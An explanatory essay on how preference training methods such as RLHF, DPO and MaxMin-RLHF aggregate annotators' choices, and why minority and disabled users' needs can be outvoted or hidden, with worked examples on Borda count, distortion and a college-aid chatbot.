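# Can preference-trained language models serve users whose needs differ sharply from the majority's?

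## Preference training and the atypical user

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on the web may be another question. Developers therefore add preference training, in which people compare the model's answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

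Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their annotators, who compared the models' answers, preferred those of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. Other companies adopted the approach. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, quotes Anthropic's description of the paid workers who select preferred outputs for its Claude models.

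Preference training uses choices from many people, and the usual methods merge them into a single score for each answer. This seems to work well for most users, but it may work badly for an atypical user, whose needs or preferences differ sharply from those of most people in the training data. Disabled learners are a good test case because their needs can differ greatly from the majority's and because schools have spent decades trying to meet them.

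### From a choice to a trained model

Training starts from a model that can already answer requests passably. Developers give it a request, sample two answers, and ask an annotator which is better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers at once, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. They collected rankings for about 33,000 requests.

Nobody can ask an annotator about every answer the model will ever give, so the developers next fit a reward model. This is a second program, which takes a request and an answer and returns one number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to the choices. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

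$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. If 73 of 100 annotators chose A over B, the gap between the two scores is about 1. The gap is the same whether each annotator would choose A about three times in four, or 73 would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. Which case holds matters greatly to an atypical user, who may be one of the 27. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying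 assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared judgment.

In the last step the language model itself changes. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the model near its starting point, so that the quantity to maximize is

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{drift from the starting model}$$

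Here drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

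The penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\beta$, affects how often the trained model gives answers that a minority prefers. In the ideal solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. If answers A and B were equally likely at the start and A scores 1 point higher, a $\beta$ of 1 makes the trained model give A 73% of the time and B 27%, which matches the split in annotators' preferences. If $\beta$ is 0.1, A becomes about 22,000 times as likely as B. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02. Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so these ratios are exaggerated, but a divided group of annotators can still produce a model that behaves as if they had all agreed.

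DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the same choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It scores an answer by how much the answer's probability has changed since the start of training, and it still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and the penalty on drift, combined in one calculation.

Preference training helps atypical users in one respect: it makes models better at following explicit requests, which are these users' main tool. The reward model scores an answer *given a request*, and a request can include "use short sentences" or "describe the picture, I can't see it." Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints of this kind more often than GPT-3 did. The worry is mostly about what the model does by default for people who don't ask, don't know what to ask for, or find that asking isn't enough.

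### Four ways to be badly served

Preference training can serve an atypical user poorly because the data includes no one like that user, because the majority outvotes the similar people it does include, because a strong need counts no more than a mild preference, or because people choose responses that don't help them. These problems need different remedies, since recruiting more people like that user helps with the first problem but not the last.

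It is hard even to check whether atypical users are missing from preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 annotators, of whom 19 answered a survey about themselves. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not disability. Such surveys can cover disability, though. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes a Google dialogue model, reports that 12% of the volunteers who answered its survey had a disability, as did 15% of the US workers who labeled answers for safety. Newer datasets are much larger but still not representative. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gathered choices from 3,603 people in five countries and asked for their own opinions, whereas many projects give annotators a rubric. The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized training, lean young, White and university-educated. *Three Models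 of RLHF Annotation* (2026) attributes the shortage of representative datasets to the cost of annotation and reliance on crowdworkers.

Two annotation practices probably make the absence worse. Ouyang and colleagues chose annotators partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. This is sensible quality control, but it could also exclude people whose rankings are unusual for good reason. Annotators were also told to infer what the writer of the request wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they could guess wrong. A sighted annotator comparing two descriptions of a chart, for example, has to imagine which one a blind reader could use. Audits of how language models serve disabled people are also relevant to this absence, as are attempts to train a model on one disabled person's data.

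Recruiting disabled annotators would help, though they would not always agree. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, used annotators with expertise in accessibility, inclusive design or adversarial testing of AI, and personal experience of conditions from low vision to limited mobility. Two of them judged each of 525 request-and-answer pairs as harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 27% of the pairs.

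*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the preference that a single reward model learns as an average of each group's preference, weighted by the group's share of the data, so a minority can be **outvoted**. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from a majority that prefers answer A 80% of the time, and 10% come from a minority that prefers it only 10% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, which corresponds to the score gap of 1 from the earlier example. Including the minority narrows the gap from about 1.4, but A still scores higher for every user, including those in the minority.

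Minority preferences are also hard to detect in the data. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money, the team usually had only one person judge each comparison, so the data seldom show which ones were in dispute. The team acknowledged this problem and suggested giving extra weight to annotators from a minority group when the text affects that group most. Gârbacea (2026) adds in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a user can be in the minority on length, formality and level of detail at once, so the losses add up. The college-aid chatbot, the MaxMin-RLHF experiments and the tests of personalized reward models on dissenting users all concern people whose preferences are in the data but are outvoted.

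**Strength of need** mostly disappears when an annotator makes a choice. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone who cares more does choose more consistently, but consistency stops at 100%. Imagine three people for whom A is better by 1 point, and a fourth for whom B is better by 10. Each of the three chooses A 73% of the time; the fourth chooses B practically always. Pool their choices and A gets about 55%, so A receives the higher score, although it brings a total benefit of 3 points where B would have brought 10. (This supposes that one person's points can be set against another's, which philosophers and economists have long disputed.)

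Halpern and colleagues show that two groups of people can produce identical choice percentages and yet differ in which answer would do them more good overall, so better analysis of the same pooled choices cannot determine which answer that is. Collecting more information from each annotator can help. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to reveal what mixture of people is in the group, while one is not. The time a person takes to choose also carries some information about how much that person cares. The main example here is the college-aid chatbot, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning* alongside a proof that preference training ranks answers by an old voting rule, the Borda count. Special education law treats strength of need differently, since a child's claim to a suitable education does not depend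 on how many classmates share the need.

People also sometimes choose answers that don't help them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two well-known errors in preference data. Longer answers look more helpful, and annotators may prefer a fluent wrong answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some choices express a preference at all. People asked to judge something unfamiliar often make up an opinion on the spot, and "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the paper's data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of the requests.

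Those ratings were of harm, on which opinions are unusually unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. Their filter also poses a particular risk to atypical people, because fatigue or trouble with reading can make someone's answers inconsistent even when the preference behind them is real.

### Preference and need

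A preference is what a person chooses, and a need is what the person requires to reach a goal. A fourteen-year-old with dyslexia, a learning disability that makes it hard to read words accurately and fluently, might ask a chatbot why the moon has phases and be shown two answers. One is six dense paragraphs. The other uses short sentences with one idea in each and suggests listening to the text read aloud. The student may well prefer the long one because it looks thorough or like what everyone else in the class gets. But if the goal is to understand why the moon has phases, the student needs whichever answer would let them explain it the next day, and that could easily be the short one.

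What a user needs from an answer depends on its purpose. In a reading lesson, a student may need to work through the harder text with support, and a simplified version would remove that practice. Neither the student's choice nor the diagnosis is enough to determine what the student needs, so someone also has to specify the answer's purpose.

Once the goal is fixed, researchers can often measure whether an answer serves it. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), researchers at Google gave 4,563 people either an original text or a version simplified by a language model, then asked multiple-choice questions about it. Readers of the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher. That is an average over a broad group, and an atypical reader might gain far more or nothing. In *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified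 Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, Säuberli, Deilen and Holzknecht (2024) tested such readers directly. They note that this is rare, since experts or crowdworkers usually judge simplified texts. They compared comprehension questions, readers' own ratings of difficulty, response times and reading speed, and found that comprehension questions were the most reliable measure for readers with intellectual disabilities.

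Preferences still matter, because the student knows things that no test will detect, such as which layout brings on a headache or how it feels to be the only one in the room with a visibly easier text. Disabled people also have good reason to be wary when someone else tells them what they need. The experiments on test accommodations and the studies of chatbot-drafted education programs both concern the gap between what people like or approve of and what helps.

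### Special education as a comparison

American schools have worked on the same problem under legal pressure for fifty years. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the US special education law first passed in 1975 under another name, guarantees every eligible child a free appropriate public education (FAPE), meaning publicly funded special teaching and related services that suit the child. A written plan, the individualized education program (IEP), sets out each child's goals, services and accommodations. In *Endrew F.* (2017), the Supreme Court considered how good that plan has to be. Parents, schools, judges and experimenters have left a long record of attempts to fit a standard service to one person, including much about what goes wrong. The comparison is limited because a school owes a public duty to a particular child, whom its staff may know for years, and parents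 can enforce that duty at a hearing or in court. No similar law requires the maker of a chatbot, a consumer product, to draw up a plan for any one user.

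## A college-aid chatbot: how preference learning combines conflicting votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that sells a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of the customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so preference training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This saves richer students a few seconds, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The example shows how a minority can lose something important even when every customer answers honestly and the training works as designed.

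Income is hidden context in this example: it affects the annotators' choices, but the reward model never receives it. To put this formally, let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ to a person whose situation is $z$. The reward model receives $a$ but not $z$, so all it can learn from is the pooled win rate

$$p(a,b)=\text{the share of people for whom } u(a,z)>u(b,z)$$

with ties counting as half. If 80% of customers are well off and all of them prefer the answer that leaves out the grant, that answer's win rate is 0.8, and nothing in the data links the other 20% to low income.

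Siththaranjan and colleagues count many other things as hidden context, such as the day of the week, the criterion an annotator had in mind, and random lapses of judgment. This broad definition makes the mathematics general, but it also puts an accidental click in the same category as a lifelong need.

### Why the scores follow a vote count

With hidden context, preference training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, or the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this ranking result for reward models, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows the same for DPO. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

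The proof is short. Suppose that each answer has a provisional score, from which the Bradley-Terry formula predicts how often it should beat each of the others. If answer A has won more often than predicted, raising its score would make the observed choices more probable, so the fitting isn't finished. It finishes only when every answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_b)}}=\sum_b p(A,b)$$

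The right side is A's Borda count multiplied by the number of answers. The left side is the same increasing function of the score, $r_A$, for every answer (if the sum includes A against itself, as half a win). An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

When people choose without error, an answer's Borda count is the share of alternatives it beats on each person's list, averaged across people. Information about the grant may be worth a hundred times as much to a low-income student as anything else the chatbot could mention, but it can rank no higher than first on that student's list, so the count doesn't reflect how strong the preference is.

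Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking does match average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because income strongly affects the value of one answer but hardly affects the others.

The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score every answer with one set of parameters, which can make their rankings worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

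Borda count can choose a minority's favorite over the majority's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. When each pair of colors is compared, red gets 7 votes in total, blue gets 6 and green gets 2, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

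This rule can favor a compromise that suits nobody especially well, because an answer does well if few people dislike it. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each bring more total benefit than medium ones. But medium summaries have the highest Borda count, so a reader who can manage only short texts would get a medium one.

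The result also depends on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. Shirali and colleagues constructed an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. Raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reversed the order of the other two. They then estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option came up for comparison could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. Even unlimited data wouldn't fix this, because the rule itself depends on how often each answer is sampled.

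### How consistent choices hide strong needs

Real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency turns out to be useful. Suppose that answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it. For 80% of users A is better by 0.1 points, and for the other 20% it is worse by 1 point. The average effect of giving A instead of B is

$$0.8\times 0.1-0.2\times 1=-0.12$$

so B is better on average. If everyone chooses without error, however, A wins 80% of the comparisons.

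Now let people choose with Bradley-Terry noise. How noisy they are depends on a number that multiplies the gap between two answers before it enters the formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this number the temperature, although a higher value means *less* noise, the reverse of the usual convention. Halpern and colleagues write it as $\eta$, which keeps it apart from the penalty on drift, $\beta$. A's win rate is then

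$$\frac{0.8}{1+e^{-0.1\eta}}+\frac{0.2}{1+e^{\eta}}$$

| Temperature | Majority who choose A | Minority who choose A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 47% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | under 0.01% | 58% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At a temperature of 1, B wins narrowly, which is the better result on average. The majority, who barely care, choose almost at random, while the minority, who have a strong need, choose B about three times in four. The Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight for small gaps, so the pooled win rate moves in proportion to the average benefit. By a temperature of 5, the minority chooses B more than 99% of the time and has no way to express a stronger preference. The majority's choices continue to grow more consistent, and A pulls ahead.

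Noisy choices therefore carry some information about how much people care. Quality control usually aims to reduce noise, but making choices more consistent loses this information. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on the winner, which discards the vote percentages. The resulting rule ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win.

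Noise helps only if people make more errors when they care less, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Fatigue or trouble with reading can cause errors even when people care a lot. If the minority in the example chose at a temperature of 1 and the majority at 10, A's win rate would rise from 58% to about 64%, and the minority's strong need would look like a mild preference.

### Distortion and Nash learning

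Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage with a quantity from voting theory called distortion. They put each user's benefit from an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion is the highest average benefit any model could have achieved, divided by the trained model's average benefit, in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. In the example above, B gives an average benefit of 0.2 and A gives 0.08, so a method that chose A could have delivered 2.5 times as much benefit by choosing B.

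Some loss is unavoidable. If each annotator supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ at high temperatures. The formula comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. The curve is steepest where two answers are nearly equal and flattens as the gap grows, so each point of benefit affects a choice more when little is at stake. Dividing the steepest slope by the average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 gives exactly this limit.

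Gölz and colleagues prove the limit using a population much like the one in the Pell Grant example. A small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a little from every answer except that one. The groups are sized so that every pair of answers splits the vote evenly. The special answer is by far the best on average, but it can't be identified from the data, and a guess among many answers will almost certainly miss it. The 80–20 example at a temperature of 5 is close to this case.

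RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without the penalty on drift, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ at high temperatures and at most the square of the formula above. With a limit on drift, its distortion can grow exponentially. In the example behind that result, most users love answer C and get a little value from answer A, while a tiny minority cares only about answer B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, so the reward model fits those well but wrongly scores B above A. If the starting model almost never produces C, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training settles on B. RLHF's errors can therefore favor a tiny minority over the majority.

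Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that meets the limit exactly, with or without a constraint on drift. It skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two versions of the language model. Each version proposes an answer, and its payoff is the chance that a random annotator prefers its answer to the other's. Training looks for a version that no rival can beat on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the outcome approximates a maximal lottery, a voting rule that assigns probabilities to the answers instead of picking a single winner. Suppose one person ranks red over blue over green, another ranks green over red over blue, and a third ranks blue over green over red. Each color loses to one other by two votes to one, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third.

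Gölz and colleagues estimate what the limit means in practice. If people choose their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time, the temperature is about 4.6, and Nash learning guarantees a distortion of at most 2.34. They call this "quite reasonable" for a worst case. The corresponding upper bound for RLHF without a limit on drift is about 5.5. Both bounds cover the worst-case population, and typical losses could be much smaller.

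Nash learning offers little to a minority, though. When one answer beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1, even if it won each vote with only 51%. With just two answers and no limit on drift, Nash learning and RLHF pick the same one. At a temperature of 10, both would leave out the Pell Grant.

Even a method with no distortion could fail the minority, because distortion concerns only the average benefit. Suppose A is better by 0.5 points for 90% of users and worse by 1 point for the other 10%. A method with no distortion would choose A because it is better by 0.35 points on average, but the 10% would be worse off. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this, calling high average benefit "necessary, but not sufficient". One response is Chakraborty and colleagues' max-min objective, which maximizes the score of the worst-off group.

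Another approach is to require a good result within each group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that uses what a service knows about its users to give different groups different answers. The groups can overlap, as when a user is both blind and dyslexic. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. With Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more benefit. Their method reduced this distortion to 1.08.

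Differences in coffee taste are mild compared with the difference between a text someone can read and one they can't. The method's requirements are also hard to meet for disabled users, because developers must name the groups in advance and the system must know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. The guarantee depends on the number of people from each group in the data, so covering a group that makes up 1% of users takes a total sample about ten times as large as covering one that makes up 10%.

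### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Pooled choices can't show which answer does more good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any preference model in which choice probabilities change smoothly with the gap between the two answers. The data also don't show what a disagreement means, which is even more basic.

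Suppose that annotators split evenly between A and B. Like the earlier split of 73 to 27, this could reflect random choice or two firm camps. It could also mean that everyone wanted to say "neither" on a form that didn't allow it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't separate these cases, however many a developer collects. Two changes to the form would do so:

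| What lies behind an even split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People choose "neither" if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wants "neither" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The distinction matters because each case calls for a different action. A developer can average out random choices, but should personalize the model if users fall into two firm camps, and should perhaps have the model ask a question if users reject both answers. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a developer who saw only anonymous choices did little better than chance at picking the right action. The developer picked reliably when the data included both repeated questions and a "neither" option.

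The "neither" option seems especially valuable for disabled annotators. A blind annotator may find two descriptions of a chart equally useless and, if forced to choose, would add a preference to the data that they don't hold. Repeated questions are harder to use in practice because the proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make a guess look like a firm preference. And when a group is perfectly consistent, asking again shows that its members disagree with the majority but not how much is at stake for them.

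*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that rankings of three or more answers, even incomplete ones, are enough to identify users' underlying preferences. Two-way comparisons are not, even with infinitely many users, if each user supplies a finite amount of data. Results in which two comparisons per person suffice rely on extra assumptions about the form that preferences take. Developers have sometimes collected longer rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did, but then split them into separate pairs for training.

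Chidambaram and colleagues use the richer data to sort annotators into types that nobody labeled in advance, and train a model for each type. This method could in principle find a group of atypical users without asking anyone about a disability, if enough of them took part.

Knowing which choices came from the same person also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of choices by one annotator are enough to estimate how much people differ on a question, which allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user judges every pair of answers, an exact correction is possible using only the cases in which all the types agree. This works because how often they agree on each answer depends on how strongly each type prefers it. Suppose A is better by 1 point for one person and B is better by 3 for another. With Bradley-Terry noise at a temperature of 1, both choose A about 3.5% of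 the time and both choose B about 25.6% of the time. The ratio of the first to the second is $e^{-2}$, and −2 is the sum of their preference gaps, 1 and −3.

Shirali and colleagues tried this correction on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Standard reward learning ranked pairs of answers correctly by average benefit 89.6% of the time, and the correction raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. These gains are modest for a dataset that would be very expensive to collect from real people, and the correction still targets the average benefit across users.

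### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which aims to detect hidden context in the comparisons developers already have. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one, for instance a bell curve with a mean and a width. A wide curve suggests that the answer's value depends on something the model can't observe.

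The researchers tested the method on a public dataset that was certain to contain hidden context. Annotators had judged half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful, and the researchers merged the halves without labels to distinguish them. They then measured the share of the variation in scores that the visible text could explain, which was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, showed the same pattern with lower numbers.

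The spread also helped with safety. Some prompts trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer by making that answer look helpful. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of such prompts. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range, the second version of their method did so for only 13%. With this scoring, its accuracy on ordinary requests was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

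This was an easy test of detection because the two halves of the data followed different instructions and were equally large. A need shared by 2% of annotators would widen the curve far less. The method also uses anonymous choices, so its estimate of the spread depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve, and a wide curve doesn't show who disagrees or why.

Scoring answers near the bottom of their range could even hurt the low-income student. Suppose leaving out the grant scores 0 for everyone, while including it scores +1 for the 20% and −0.1 for the 80%. Including it has the higher average but the lower worst case, so a cautious system would leave it out. This caution guards against answers that someone strongly dislikes, but the student is harmed by what the answer omits. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend that developers read the answers with wide curves themselves, which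 seems more promising for atypical users. A person who saw that information about the Pell Grant divided the annotators could probably guess why.

### When the prompt reveals the need

However, the Borda theorem applies to each prompt separately, and context is hidden only if the prompt omits it. If a student writes, "My parents earn $30,000 a year. How can I pay for college?", a wealthy annotator can see that the answer should mention the Pell Grant. Annotators would then mostly agree, and a reward model trained on their choices could score the answer correctly for that student while still favoring answers without the grant for others.

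Brodkey and colleagues make the same point with a minimal example. Two equally common types of user prefer opposite answers, and each user gets a benefit of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Always giving the same answer, or choosing between the two at random, cannot raise the average benefit above 0.5. A model that can tell the types apart can give everyone a benefit of 1. Chatbots increasingly have the means to tell users apart, through custom instructions, settings and memory of earlier conversations.

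The reply greatly narrows the problem, but difficulties remain. Annotators who have never used a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) may agree on what works with one and still be wrong. The reward model also needs enough prompts of this kind in its training data to learn from. Audits of how language models serve disabled people provide some evidence on what happens when users state their needs.

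A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant has no reason to mention family income when asking how to choose a college, so the people who most need the information are also the least likely to write a prompt that would bring it up. A chatbot could ask about money, or add one sentence saying that families with low incomes should look into the grant. The sentence would barely inconvenience richer students, and since Borda count favors answers that few people mind, an answer that included it might even win the vote if it were among those compared. This solution works for a fact that fits into one sentence, but not for a student who needs the whole answer in a different form and doesn't know that such a form is available.

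## The MaxMin-RLHF experiments on majority and minority groups

The college-aid chatbot, which was never trained, illustrates how a majority could outvote a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models on conflicting preferences, varied the size of the minority, and measured how the minority fared. They also proved that a model trained on pooled preferences must fall short for a distinctive group. They call this an impossibility result and believe it is the first of its kind for RLHF. Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model for whichever group is currently worst off.

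### How far a group is from the average

Take one request and two answers, A and B. Let $\eta_u$ be group $u$'s share of the comparisons and $p_u$ the probability that a member of the group prefers A. Across all annotators, the probability of choosing A is

$$p=\sum_u \eta_u\,p_u$$

If the reward model predicts A with probability $q$, fitting it means minimizing

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. This produces the weighted mixture described earlier, in which the separate $p_u$ no longer appear.

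In the earlier example of a 90% majority and a 10% minority, the mixture of 0.73 is 0.07 from the majority's preference and 0.63 from the minority's. Each distance is the 0.7 gap between the two groups multiplied by the other group's share. The mixture therefore fits a group worse when its preference is further from the other group's and when the group is smaller.

The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues turns this distance into a minimum loss, which they call the alignment gap. It compares the best possible model for group $u$ alone with the model trained on everyone's pooled choices, using group $u$'s own scores minus the penalty on drift. The gap satisfies

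$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{C}{\beta^2}\,\big[\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)\big]^2$$

Here $\beta$ is the penalty on drift and $C$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on group size. The distinctiveness term, $\varepsilon$, is group $u$'s distance from some reference group, minus the largest distance between that reference group and any other group. With only two groups, it is the distance between them. The published formula omits the square, but the preceding step of the proof requires it. Since $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ is less than 1, squaring it makes the guaranteed gap smaller.

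The proof assumes unlimited data, a minimum probability for every answer, and a linear reward, in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that one set of weights can reproduce the mixture exactly, which is rarely true. Because $\varepsilon$ must be positive, the theorem doesn't cover a group whose preferences lie between those of other groups. This exclusion makes sense because the average may suit such a group well, as medium-length summaries suited the users in the middle in Shirali and colleagues' example.

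"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result. The bound also applies to two groups of equal size, and it measures loss against a model tailored to one group. When groups want opposite things, no single model, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, can serve each group as well as a model tailored to it. The more useful part of the theorem is that the guaranteed loss grows as a group becomes smaller or more unusual.

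### Movie reviews and chat answers

In the smaller of the two language experiments, GPT-2, an early language model, completed movie reviews. The majority group, with 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority group, with the other 20%, preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF with a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case for MaxMin-RLHF because neither group cared about the other's criterion, so neither had to give anything up.

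The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and groups whose preferences directly conflicted. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators, following a one-line instruction for each group. In one pair of groups, the majority wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, while the minority wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. Its last column weights the two groups by their share of the training data.

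| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.689 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, so even at a ratio of 2:1 the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy would be about the same at 10:1 as at 1:1 if the test users came in the same proportions as the training users.

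Chakraborty and colleagues then trained chat models and had GPT-4 judge, on behalf of each group, whether the trained models' answers were better than the original Tulu2-7B's. Each cell in the next table gives the majority's win rate and then the minority's. A win rate below 50% means training made the model worse for that group.

| What the majority and minority want | Ordinary RLHF, 10:1 | Ordinary RLHF, 1:1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
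|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary level / PhD level | 55.1% / 45.1% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 57.5% / 60.0% |
| Concise / very informative | 54.0% / 46.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 56.0% / 45.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

Compared with ordinary RLHF at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF raises the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points without lowering the majority's. However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned from groups of equal size, so ordinary RLHF at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Compared with ordinary RLHF at 1:1, the minority gains about 8, 2 and 3 points in the three pairs of groups. The test also used only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 7 points. The benefit is believable because the minority gains in all three pairs, but its size is uncertain.

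### How the remedy works

MaxMin-RLHF sorts annotators into groups by expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and fitting a model to each guess. It then trains the language model on the resulting reward models:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable each reward model makes that person's choices, and assign the person to the model that fits best.
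3. Refit each reward model using only the choices of the annotators assigned to it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. Have the language model answer some requests, and find the group whose reward model gives the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's score, with the usual penalty on drift, and return to step 4, since a different group may now be lowest.

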